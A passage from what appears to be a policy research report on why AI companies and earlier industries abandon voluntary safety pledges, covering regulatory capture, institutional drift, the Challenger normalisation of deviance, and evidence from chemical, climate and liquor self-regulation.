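The public interest is difficult to define. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket looking for it in the laws a legislature has passed. This works for a drug regulator with a clear legal mandate but is less useful for AI, where few statutes have dealt with catastrophic risk. An investigator might instead have to use the aims a bill stated before lobbyists influenced it, and opponents could reasonably reply that the bill was bad.

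A decision that benefits an industry is also easily mistaken for capture. In 1927 the American radio regulator refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Moss and Carpenter report that a closer study found no evidence of improper pressure from broadcasters, though historians had long seen the decision as a favour to existing stations. Listeners and radio manufacturers had supported it too. Regulators of complicated industries may also rely on firms' expertise and make decisions that favour those firms while trying to serve the public.

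Claims of regulatory capture in AI often rest on weaker evidence. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* identified 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture in 100 news articles published around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. These cases are useful for deciding where to investigate, but they don't establish that any policy would have been different without the companies' influence.

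Moss and Carpenter also separate weak capture from strong. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that would make the regulation worth having. Capture is strong if

B − K − C < η.

Suppose B is 100, K is 60 and η is 0. If capture costs the public 25, the regulation still leaves the public 15 better off. Capture is then weak, and it makes sense to improve the rule. If capture costs 50, the public would be better off without the regulation, and capture is strong. Strong capture doesn't require much influence if the rule's net benefit is small. A rule with benefits of 65 and costs of 60 becomes harmful once capture costs more than 5. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare.

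Firms may also use their influence to remove a rule or prevent one, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture. Moss and Carpenter think this is probably now much more common than lobbying for more regulation, because so many modern rules on health, safety and the environment impose costs on industry. In the example, if a firm blocked the law, the public would lose the entire net benefit of 40. Corrosive capture is the form most relevant to voluntary pledges, because it can remove the law that the pledges were meant to prevent.

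### How capture could lead to withdrawal

Regulatory capture affects public rules and the people who make them. A voluntary pledge belongs to the firm, which can rewrite its own safety framework without capturing anyone. Capture therefore helps to explain a withdrawal only if the industry's influence over government changed what the pledge was worth to the firm.

The most direct way is to remove the threat of a law. The developer in the earlier example has a pledge that costs it $6 million a year after the gain in reputation, and it faces a possible law that would cost it $40 million. Suppose it can also spend $3 million on lobbying. The chance that the law passes is 0.5 if the firm does nothing, 0.3 if it only makes the pledge, 0.1 if it only lobbies, and 0.05 if it does both.

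| The firm's choice | Pledge, less reputation | Lobbying | Expected cost of the law | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Pledge only | 6 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Lobbying only | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Both | 6 | 3 | 2 | 11 |

A firm that cannot lobby makes the pledge. Once lobbying is available, the firm does better to lobby and drop it.

The pledge may help the lobbying succeed. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety frameworks and evaluations can steer governments towards voluntary standards. Companies present their evaluations as rigorous enough to govern their own models, but say the science is too young for detailed laws. When California was considering the safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, described the immaturity of evaluations as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

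Yew and Judge don't claim that the evaluations are useless. The companies' two positions don't contradict each other, because a firm can correct its own policy much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But if the pledge makes lobbying more persuasive, the firm has reason to keep it while lawmakers are deciding on the bill, and may drop it afterwards. For example, if lobbying without a pledge cuts the chance of the law only to 0.4, it costs the firm 3 + 16 = 19 in total, compared with 11 for lobbying with a pledge.

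Industry isn't always responsible when the threat of legislation weakens. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes a belief among policymakers that removing safety oversight will help their country win an AI race and so make it more secure. Officials who believe this may abandon a bill without being lobbied, and firms will have the same reason to drop their pledges. Calling this capture would require evidence that companies encouraged the belief and that the belief changed the officials' decision.

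Capture can also produce a law that is too weak. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) reports that the experts interviewed were worried about this as well as about having no law at all. If a statute adopts the least demanding promises companies have already made, a firm that promised more may get little credit for the difference. Customers can treat compliance with the law as good enough, and legislators may consider the matter settled. The firm then has reason to cut its promises back to the legal minimum.

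*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company building a general-purpose AI system that others adapt for particular uses. A weak safety standard that applies only to the adapting companies can make the final product less safe, presumably because the original developer can leave more of the safety work to them. Suitable standards for both improve safety and performance, partly because they work as a commitment device. The regulator in this model is not captured, so a weak law that reduces safety is not in itself a sign of capture.

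Laws such as California's SB 53 can make pledges harder to break, but a company that can be fined for breaking an ambitious pledge has a reason to make a more modest one. Some withdrawals around the time such a law takes effect may therefore be attempts to avoid liability, even if the industry had no influence on the law.

Finally, officials can reward firms for giving up restraints or punish firms that keep them. The developer's pledge originally earned it $12 million a year at a cost of $10 million, so a government contract conditional on dropping the pledge would be enough if it brought in more than $2 million a year in profit. In a real dispute over limits on military uses of AI, the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction on 26 March 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent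 for Major Governmental AI Deployments*.

This case looks more like the reverse of capture, since the government was pressuring the firm. It would fit Carpenter and Moss's definition only if Anthropic's competitors had sought the designation and helped bring it about. The designation would then resemble the control over entry that Stigler described, because it could keep a rival out of a government market.

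### The charge that safety advocacy is itself capture

Some critics think the companies making safety pledges are themselves attempting capture. On this view, these companies call for regulation because they can afford to comply and their smaller rivals can't. Metcalf (2025) warns in *AI safety and regulatory capture* that AI safety has enormous potential for this sort of abuse. Dickinson (2026) argues more generally in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws aimed at a new technology tend to entrench established firms, and that long-standing general law can deal with most of the harms.

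Regulation can burden small firms more than large ones because some compliance costs are the same regardless of a firm's size. A cost of $10 million a year is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 20 per cent for one with sales of $50 million. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives two of Peltzman's examples: large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe much more easily than small ones, and many smaller American banks disappeared after the financial reforms of 2010.

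Some of the people calling for the rules can also be sincere. The "bootleggers and Baptists" theory takes its name from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the bans were good for business. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, which leaves the established AI companies as the bootleggers.

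The companies' behaviour doesn't fit this story very well, because firms don't usually spend money opposing laws that would protect them from competition. SB 1047 would have applied only to the largest developers and a narrow class of advanced models, yet large parts of the technology industry fought it hard, as AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out. Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy* likewise argues that giant technology companies mostly lobby against rules that threaten their profits.

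Critics can answer that an exemption for small firms may not last. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) notes that a threshold set at the level of today's most advanced models will soon cover many more, including those of smaller companies that may struggle to comply. Ball suggests regulating particular companies rather than models, which would reduce this problem.

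Even when a rule helps large firms, this doesn't prove that they obtained it for that purpose. Carpenter and Moss criticise earlier studies for inferring such a purpose from the fact that workplace and environmental rules fell harder on small businesses. A rule may favour large firms and still protect the public. If a safety law has a net benefit of 40 and the harm from lost competition is 15, it would be better to amend the law than to abandon it.

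Yew and Judge instead accuse companies of using safety measures to avoid binding law. A company trying to burden its rivals should support a strict bill, while one trying to avoid regulation should oppose it. A company might also support a weak bill to prevent a stricter one, so the amendments it requested also matter. A company that hopes to impose its standards on competitors has good reason to keep following them while a law is possible, so abandoning a burdensome pledge at that point would be evidence against that motive.

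### Telling capture from competition

If firms withdraw commitments because the industry has weakened the threat of a law, the lobbying should come first, then the law should become less likely, and then the firms should withdraw. If competition is responsible, the withdrawal should follow a rival's advance, whatever is happening in the legislature.

| Evidence | Capture that weakens the threat of law | Competition |
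|---|---|---|
| A strict law remains likely | Firms keep their pledges | Firms under pressure from rivals withdraw anyway |
| Which promises go | Any costly promise that mattered to lawmakers, including testing and reporting | Mainly promises that delay a release |
| Which firms withdraw | Firms facing the same government, including a comfortable leader | Firms whose rivals are catching up or pulling ahead |
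| The threat of law returns | Firms restore their pledges | Firms wait until their rivals show restraint |

Weak laws and official rewards would affect voluntary commitments differently. After a weak law passes, firms would likely reduce their promises to roughly what the statute requires. If officials are offering rewards, a firm would likely drop the specific restraint those officials object to, soon after an offer or a threat.

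Lobbying before a withdrawal is only modest evidence that the lobbying led to it, because large companies lobby all the time and almost any withdrawal will follow some lobbying. The evidence is stronger if a company campaigned against a particular bill, legislators changed or abandoned that bill in response, and the company then dropped the matching promise. However, an election could also lead legislators to change or abandon the bill and the company to drop its promise, without any lobbying. A company that expects its campaign to succeed may also drop its promise before legislators vote on the bill, which would reverse the order of those two events.

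The two causes can together lead a firm to withdraw a pledge that it would have kept under either one alone. Suppose a pledge returns 12 and costs 10. If a new rival raises the cost to 11, the firm keeps the pledge. It also keeps the pledge if lobbying instead reduces the return to 10.5. If both happen, the pledge costs 11 and returns only 10.5, so the firm withdraws it.

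## Theory: how governance changes step by step

Competition and capture both explain why a firm would decide to withdraw a promise. But a firm can also move far from its promise without anyone deciding that it should. Political scientists have studied such changes in laws and public institutions, and sociologists have studied them in organisations that run dangerous machinery.

Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), cite the British House of Lords. The early Labour Party wanted to abolish this unelected chamber of aristocrats but never did. Governments instead cut its powers in 1911, added members appointed for life in 1958, and removed most of the hereditary members at the end of the century. By 2006 the chamber had a reputation for defending civil liberties, though no single reform had that effect.

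Governance drift is the same process inside a firm. Streeck and Thelen complained in 2005 that scholars tended to class such gradual changes as minor adjustments and so underestimated how much had changed.

### Four ways a rule can change

Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four types of gradual change, which they take from Streeck and Thelen's *Beyond Continuity* (2005). The invented developer from earlier, which promised to filter out 99 per cent of attack requests, can illustrate each one.

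Displacement means replacing old rules with new ones. It can happen overnight, but it is gradual when the new rules compete with the old and people slowly switch, as they did when markets developed alongside state control in China. The developer might let its product teams choose between the filter test and a written argument that the model is safe. If the written argument is quicker, every team may be using it within a year, and deleting the filter test would then seem routine.

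Layering means adding new rules on top of or beside old ones. European conservatives who couldn't dismantle public pensions added voluntary private ones, hoping these would become more important over time. The developer might keep its filter rule but give approved customers unfiltered access. If those customers account for 2 per cent of use at first and 60 per cent two years later, the share of use covered by the rule falls from 98 per cent to 40 per cent.

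Drift, or policy drift, occurs when a rule stays the same while circumstances change what it achieves. A developer might promise to block 99 per cent of attack requests to its model. If the model receives 1,000 such requests a day, ten get through. If attackers then automate their work and send a million a day, 10,000 get through, even though the developer has kept its promise.

Hacker (2004) argued in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* that drift is often deliberate. In 1974, the US Congress exempted employers' self-funded health plans from state regulation, and almost nobody noticed. Companies rushed to set up such plans. They could then avoid new state rules by preventing Congress from amending the exemption. Similarly, a developer that knows about the 10,000 requests and rejects a proposal for a stricter standard has made a choice, even though the wording of its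 policy has not changed.

Conversion means that people interpret an unchanged rule in a new way. In the early 1980s, a French government passed laws to strengthen trade unions, but employers used ambiguities in the laws to promote company-level bodies that competed with the unions. Similarly, the developer could decide that a "preview" open to a million customers is not a "release", and that the filter rule therefore doesn't apply.

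Mahoney and Thelen argue that the type of change depends on whether a rule's defenders can block changes and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rule. Hacker used similar conditions but also considered how strong a policy's supporters were, and he reached different conclusions.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Change is easy to block** | Mahoney and Thelen: layering. Hacker: drift | Mahoney and Thelen: drift. Hacker: conversion |
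| **Change is hard to block** | Mahoney and Thelen: displacement. Hacker: layering | Mahoney and Thelen: conversion. Hacker: open revision |

The two accounts differ in every cell, partly because they use "drift" differently. Hacker's typical case is a precise rule that nobody can update. Mahoney and Thelen also count lax enforcement as drift, such as when American workplace safety inspections are stricter under some presidents than others.

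They do agree that when a rule is vague and hard to amend, its text stays the same while practice changes. AI safety frameworks are often vague already and may become harder to amend. Zhu (2026) notes in *Silent Revision* that California now requires large developers to publish a justification within thirty days of any material modification. If such duties make companies reluctant to edit their frameworks, more of the change may occur in how the frameworks are interpreted and enforced, which comparing versions of the text won't reveal.

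People who change a rule don't necessarily oppose it. Some depend on it, like the fraudsters in Kenya who sold forged land documents to buyers who trusted the official system. Mahoney and Thelen call such people parasites because they undermine an institution they need. An AI company's sales team could do the same if it used the safety framework's reputation to win customers while pressing for a lenient reading of the rules in every deal.

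### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the decision to launch to what she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept something their own standards originally ruled out.

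The shuttle's design did not allow for any erosion of the O-rings. When engineers found some after the second flight, they calculated that the rings could tolerate more damage than that, and they accepted the erosion. Vaughan's chapter in a NASA (2006) history volume describes how this decision became a precedent. Engineers came to take further erosion as a sign that the joint was working as predicted. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) likened the engineers' record of past flights to "an elastic waistband, expanding to hold larger deviations".

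The warnings were also hard to interpret. Flights with damage alternated with flights without it, so each repair seemed to have worked. In January 1985 a shuttle stood on the launch pad through three nights of unprecedented cold, and during the launch hot gas eroded one ring and reached its backup. This alarmed the engineers at first, but they then reasoned that the backup was undamaged and that such cold was unlikely to return. Research on how cold affected the rings remained a low priority.

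That July, after a backup ring in another joint eroded, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches. The booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, regularly waived it, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold forecast for the morning. In a conference call, managers asked them to prove that it was unsafe to fly, though normally they had to prove that it was safe. The engineers had no test data on cold and erosion, and the launch went ahead. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later wrote of the earlier decisions to keep flying that "taken one at a time, each decision seemed correct."

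The underlying mistake is to compare each result with the last one accepted instead of with the original standard. Suppose the invented developer's filter lets through ten of 1,000 test requests, which is the promised limit. At each later release, the team accepts a result up to a quarter worse than the previous one, because the previous one caused no trouble. After seven releases, as many as 10 × 1.25⁷, or about 48, could get through. A reviewer who sees only the last two results would find a modest slip, but checking against the promised limit would have shown a breach at the first of those seven releases.

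NASA had reviewers who might have made that check. Vaughan attributes their failure to structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work hides the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight. Each launch went through four levels of review, but all of them depended on the project engineers' analysis, which classed the erosion as acceptable. The internal safety offices had lost staff and got their funding from the organisation they were checking. An external panel was independent but inspected infrequently. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the official who headed the flight readiness review did not know that Mulloy had imposed and waived launch constraints.

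Structural secrecy can arise without anyone lying. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident was harsher, finding that NASA minimised the problems with the booster joints in briefings and reports as they grew worse. It also found that Morton Thiokol had reversed its advice against launching in order to accommodate a major customer. Normalisation may explain why years of erosion seemed tolerable, but commercial pressure helps to explain why the engineers' final objection did not stop the launch.

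In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting strikes by foam that broke off the fuel tank. The board that investigated the accident found the same pattern as before Challenger. This supports Vaughan's theory, but the evidence is not fully independent, because Vaughan worked for the board and wrote most of the chapter that compares the two accidents. Both cases also drew attention because they ended in disaster. Organisations that accepted small deviations and never had an accident attract no such inquiry, so these cases can't show how often normalisation leads to serious harm.

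### Why the steps go in one direction

A precedent makes the next deviation easier to accept, but it doesn't explain why people keep wanting to deviate. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, proposed everyday pressure as the reason. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* summarises the model as a space of possible behaviour with three boundaries. They mark where the organisation fails economically, where the workload becomes unacceptable, and where the work is no longer safe.

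Managers push for lower costs, which moves the organisation away from economic failure. Staff look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from overwork. Both pressures tend to move it towards the safety boundary. People make many small adjustments, some in the other direction, but on average behaviour "will very likely migrate toward the boundary of acceptable performance" (Rasmussen, in a caption reproduced in Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries*, 2021).

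Suppose the developer's staff are short of time and cut their filter test from 1,000 attack requests to 100. They keep the 99 per cent standard, so one request may now get through instead of ten. A filter that lets through 2 per cent of requests, twice the limit, would pass the longer test about 1 per cent of the time and the shorter one about 40 per cent of the time. The team sees at once how much work it has saved, but it may not notice the loss of safety for years, particularly if a second safeguard catches most of what the filter misses.

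At NASA, the pressure came from tight budgets and launch schedules. At an AI company, it could come from a rival's new model, so drift and competition are compatible explanations. Competition can cause a withdrawal that happens through small adjustments. In that case, however, nobody ever compares keeping the whole promise with withdrawing it, as the firm in the earlier keep-or-withdraw inequality does. Rasmussen's model also implies that the drift should slow when the pressure eases. The model would not explain why a company kept loosening its rules after its lead had grown and its staff had more time.

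### Policies for display

Some policies were never closely connected to the work they were supposed to govern. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, and keep them separate from their daily work. This gap between stated policy and actual conduct is called decoupling. For example, an AI company might publish a strict testing policy to reassure governments but still let its engineers decide when a model is ready.

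In 1989, Nils Brunsson described a related pattern that he called organised hypocrisy. An organisation facing conflicting demands may satisfy one group with what it says, another with what it formally decides and a third with what it does. Suppose a developer's safety staff want to delay a model and its investors want it on sale in March. The chief executive can give a speech about caution and a committee can resolve to strengthen the filters, while the company still starts selling in March. On this view, stronger public language is not good evidence of stronger safeguards, because the language may substitute for them.

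Decoupling and structural secrecy can both leave a company's public account of its policy incomplete, but Zhu points out that they predict different omissions. If the cause is structural secrecy, the people who write the list of changes leave out whatever they didn't know about or pay attention to, so loosened rules should be missing about as often as tightened ones. If the cause is decoupling, the company should disclose less about changes that reflect badly on it, so loosened rules should be missing more often than tightened ones.

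The test has to compare the share of loosenings left out of the published list of changes with the share of tightenings left out. Suppose a new version of a policy loosens 30 rules and tightens ten, and the list omits half of each. The company has reported both kinds equally well, even though 15 of the 20 omissions are loosenings. Decoupling predicts a higher omission rate for loosenings, as there would be if the list left out 20 of the 30 loosenings (67 per cent) and two of the ten tightenings (20 per cent).

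Zhu found that lists of changes to AI safety frameworks omit loosenings more often than other changes, but cautions that this doesn't show that anyone meant to hide them. The people who write the lists may be enthusiastic about the new measures they have worked on. Internal records would be better evidence of intent. An email asking a colleague to leave a deletion off the list would point to concealment, whereas a board surprised to learn of the deletion would fit structural secrecy.

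### Can any history be called drift?

The main objection to drift as an explanation is that it is too easy to apply in hindsight. Anyone who knows that a policy ended up weaker can pick out the edits that weakened it and present them as a trend. Hacker's conditions for drift also differ from Mahoney and Thelen's, which adds to the problem because a researcher can usually find one set that fits the case. To avoid this, researchers need to choose the starting date and decide what counts as a loosening before they examine the record, and accept that some records would count against drift.

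One such record is a single decisive change. If we score the protection a policy provides from 0 to 100, a policy that goes from 100 to 88, 76, 64, 52 and 40 has drifted. One that goes from 100 to 98, 99, 97 and then 40 ends at the same score, but it lost 57 of the 60 points in one step. Somebody probably decided on that step, and competition or capture may explain why.

Another is a record in which steps tighten a policy as often as they loosen it. Gradual change can go in either direction. Mahoney and Thelen describe how the US Congress created a deliberately weak equal employment commission in 1964, and how officials, civil rights groups and courts then used it to build one of the world's strongest affirmative action regimes. If each of eight independent changes were equally likely to tighten or loosen a policy, five or more would loosen it 36 per cent of the time, so five loosening changes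 out of eight would be weak evidence of drift. Seven or more would loosen it only 3.5 per cent of the time. However, edits that a company makes in one revision aren't independent, and a simple count gives a corrected footnote the same weight as a deleted pause pledge.

A defender of the theory can reply that the small steps made the large one easier. Hacker makes a version of this argument, suggesting that gradual changes that weaken a policy's supporters make the policy easier to eliminate later. The claim is reasonable, but unless researchers can test it, defenders of drift could use it to explain away almost any counterexample. Researchers would need evidence that an early step removed someone who could have blocked the later one, or that the people who made the final decision relied on the earlier changes as precedents. They can look for it through process tracing, which tests rival explanations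 of a single case against dated evidence.

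## Evidence from earlier industries

Older industries have made and broken enough voluntary promises for researchers to test parts of these theories. The most thorough tests concern Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical companies set up in 1989. Federal law separately required both members and non-members to report their toxic emissions, so outsiders could compare the two groups' emissions.

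### The chemical industry's promise

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created the Responsible Care programme after the Bhopal accident and years of worsening public opinion. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Every company in the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices in total. The codes specified activities but not the results firms had to achieve. One required ongoing cuts in waste but set no minimum, so a company could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

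Each firm graded its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox asked whether such a programme could work without penalties. Embarrassment in front of other chief executives, new professional norms and shared technical advice might be enough to change what firms did. But the programme might also attract firms that wanted membership as protection against lawsuits and campaigners, and that would make less effort once they had joined.

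King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the firms were members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of the same size in the same line of business.

Because firms chose whether to join, comparing members' progress with that of other firms does not reliably show whether a programme worked. Members were larger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more for their size and sector. Heavy polluters will improve slowly even in a programme that helps them if their pollution is hard to cut, or quickly even in a useless one if they still have cheap cuts to make.

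King and Lenox first used a regression to compare members with non-members of similar size, visibility, sector and existing emissions. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly relative to their sectors. The gap was statistically significant but small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement.

King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left the programme. This controls for every lasting difference between firms, even unmeasured ones, but it relies on the few firms whose membership changed. The estimate still suggested that membership slowed improvement, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. They were therefore more confident that membership hadn't sped up improvement than that it had slowed it down.

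After 1990, non-members' annual rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could truthfully report large cuts that Responsible Care had probably not caused. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have had more effect on non-members, by drawing attention to them.

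The study's models explain only a small part of the variation in firms' improvement, because emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment. Members may have reported their early emissions more fully than other firms did, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also objected that too few plants had changed status for the before-and-after comparison to show much, and that the output data King and Lenox used were unreliable. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80 on the official form.

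To deal with self-selection, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for instrumental variables, meaning factors that push a company towards membership but don't otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, if officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, membership costs Dow less because it already has to make some of the cuts. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly affect the Louisiana plant, so any difference it makes there should come from membership.

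They applied this method to 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. Before the correction, members appeared to emit about 20 per cent more toxic air pollution per employee than similar non-members. The correction reduced the gap to between 3 and 5 per cent, so most of the original gap reflected which firms had joined. The remaining gap could have been chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. That range also makes a large benefit from membership unlikely.

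The version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, enough to cancel three to four years of average progress. The earlier version did not find that joining did harm, but it found no benefit either.

The method would fail if employees at one plant shared ways to pollute less with the company's other plants. If Dow's engineers took what they had learned in New Jersey to Louisiana, the estimate of the programme's effect would wrongly include the reductions they made there. That error would make the programme look better than it was, so it couldn't explain the poor result. The number of employees is also an imperfect measure of a plant's output.

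Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also tested Dawson and Segerson's prediction that some members of a voluntary programme will cut pollution while others free ride. They found a statistically significant reduction at only about 1 per cent of members' plants, a much smaller share than the model requires for the contributing members to hold a programme together. They also cite Givel's study of the association's once-confidential documents, which concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If so, the programme could succeed without reducing pollution.

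*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants over the same years and also corrected for self-selection, found that membership did reduce accidents. One likely reason is that an explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and injures its own staff, while people who live nearby bear most of the harm from routine emissions. Members may have followed the codes where doing so also protected them.

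The programme became stricter in 2005, when it made independent certification compulsory for every participant, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The Tuck School of Business says a federal report gave King and Lenox's research some of the credit for the improvement. The trade body, now called the American Chemistry Council, reports nearly 1,200 member facilities under third-party audit in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). Weak self-regulation can therefore improve without collapsing first, although compulsory certification took sixteen years in this case.

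### Inspection and threats

Inspectors can also make a firm's promises more reliable. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. They examined which of the facilities that had promised to police themselves later improved their compliance.

Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a history of breaking the rules. The latter finding weakens the case for using self-regulation to reform the worst firms.

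Close surveillance by the regulator helps firms keep their commitments, but an explicit threat doesn't. A threatened firm may promise whatever will make the threat go away, and the threat ends as soon as the regulator accepts the promise. Surveillance continues afterwards. It also covers competitors, so a firm that spends money on compliance has less reason to fear that a rival is saving money by cheating.

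This complicates the view that firms keep their pledges for as long as a law seems likely. The threat of a law may lead firms to make pledges but do little to make firms keep them. A government that wants AI companies to follow their safety frameworks would then need some way to check what the companies do internally, even if it also had a bill ready.

Short and Toffel's study doesn't prove that inspection caused the better behaviour. Regulators choose where to inspect, and a firm that volunteers without being threatened may care more about complying, so removing threats would not necessarily make reluctant firms more willing to comply. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence.

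### Emissions targets that vanished

Chemical companies stayed in Responsible Care but did little. Many companies with climate targets stopped mentioning them. In 2017 the airline Finnair announced that by 2020 it would cut the carbon intensity of its business by about 17 per cent from 2013 levels. In 2020 Finnair did not mention the target in its financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set two new goals instead, for 2025 and 2045.

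*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) looks for vanished targets among 1,041 firms with emissions targets due in 2020. The firms had reported these targets to CDP, which runs the largest database of corporate climate disclosures. The study includes only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 per cent of a firm's direct emissions or those from the energy it bought. It classes a target as vanished if the firm stopped reporting on it before meeting it and before the final results were due. The sample excludes firms that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether.

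| Outcome | Firms | Share | Announced the outcome in a press release | Outcome appeared in the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Vanished | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

Firms replaced some of the vanished targets with more ambitious ones, so a missing target is not always a retreat. But the researchers could work out the outcome for firms that had promised to cut their total emissions, and 63.2 per cent of those firms would have missed their targets. If the same rate held for all 320 firms whose targets vanished, about 290 firms in the sample missed their targets, more than three times as many as reported doing so. The pandemic doesn't explain the disappearances, because only 15 per cent of them happened in 2020.

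Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that had reported a missed target to CDP. Only 26 of those 78 acknowledged the failure in their reports, and 16 used a plain word such as "failed" or "missed".

Share prices did not move significantly in the three days around the release of the results, and firms that missed their targets did not face significantly more shareholder proposals on the environment. Their media coverage did not become significantly more negative. Their environmental ratings did not fall significantly either, except for one rating of firms that had missed unambitious targets. Yet media coverage and ratings had both improved when firms first announced the targets.

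This finding matters for the keep-or-withdraw inequality, which assumes that a firm loses the reputation gain from a pledge when it drops the pledge. The developer in the original example paid $10 million a year and got back $4 million in reputation and $8 million in avoided regulation. If it can drop the pledge quietly and retain the $4 million, keeping the pledge gains it only the $8 million in avoided regulation, which is less than the $10 million cost, so it drops the pledge.

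Shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz fell by 4.2 and 5.8 per cent, relative to what the researchers would have expected, in the ten days after news headlines reported that the firms had missed their targets. Both firms faced shareholder proposals on the environment the next year. Two cases are weak evidence that the headlines caused the falls, since other news also moves share prices. But all three firms whose failures were reported in the press had admitted them in their own reports, so the few penalties that exist may fall on the most candid firms.

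Targets vanished more often in countries that required environmental disclosure (34 per cent) than elsewhere (22 per cent), based on country figures from Jiang and colleagues. They suggest that firms under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it publicly. They also note that firms in the other countries may have reported successes less accurately. Targets vanished less often in countries with a freer press and among firms whose emissions got more media attention.

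All these outcomes are based on firms' own reports to CDP. The firms in the sample also had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP, and firms that set targets in later years tended to have worse records. A study of targets due in 2030 might therefore find more failures.

### How liquor came to American television

American distillers agreed in 1936, three years after Prohibition ended, not to advertise on the radio, and they extended the ban to television in 1948. No law required this, but temperance campaigners were pressing Congress to restrict alcohol advertising, and the ban gave legislators less reason to act. Brewers and winemakers made no such promise, and their commercials became familiar on television.

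By the 1990s, distillers had been losing ground to beer and wine for more than a decade. In May 1996 the US Supreme Court struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices, which made any future law against liquor commercials harder to defend. That June, Seagram, one of the largest distillers, showed a commercial for its Crown Royal whisky on a station in Corpus Christi, Texas. In November the Distilled Spirits Council, the industry's trade body, repealed its voluntary ban on broadcast advertising for all members.

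President Clinton criticised the decision, and the head of the federal broadcasting regulator called for an inquiry, but no federal ban followed. The big broadcast networks continued to refuse liquor commercials, while cable channels and some local stations accepted them. In December 2001, NBC agreed to show them, but it reversed that decision about three months later after an outcry.

The distillers' ban on television advertising had lasted 48 years, longer than the theory of free riding might suggest. No distiller could break it secretly, because advertisements only work if people see them. Any distiller that cheated could expect its rivals to follow at once, which would leave it with higher advertising bills and little advantage. But the distillers couldn't control competition from beer and wine, and Seagram had less to fear from retaliation if its rivals' advertisements also helped spirits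 win back drinkers.

Seagram's commercial came only weeks after the Supreme Court's decision, but the timing doesn't show that the decision led to it. Sales had been falling for years, and the company may already have been planning the campaign.

### The banks' climate alliance

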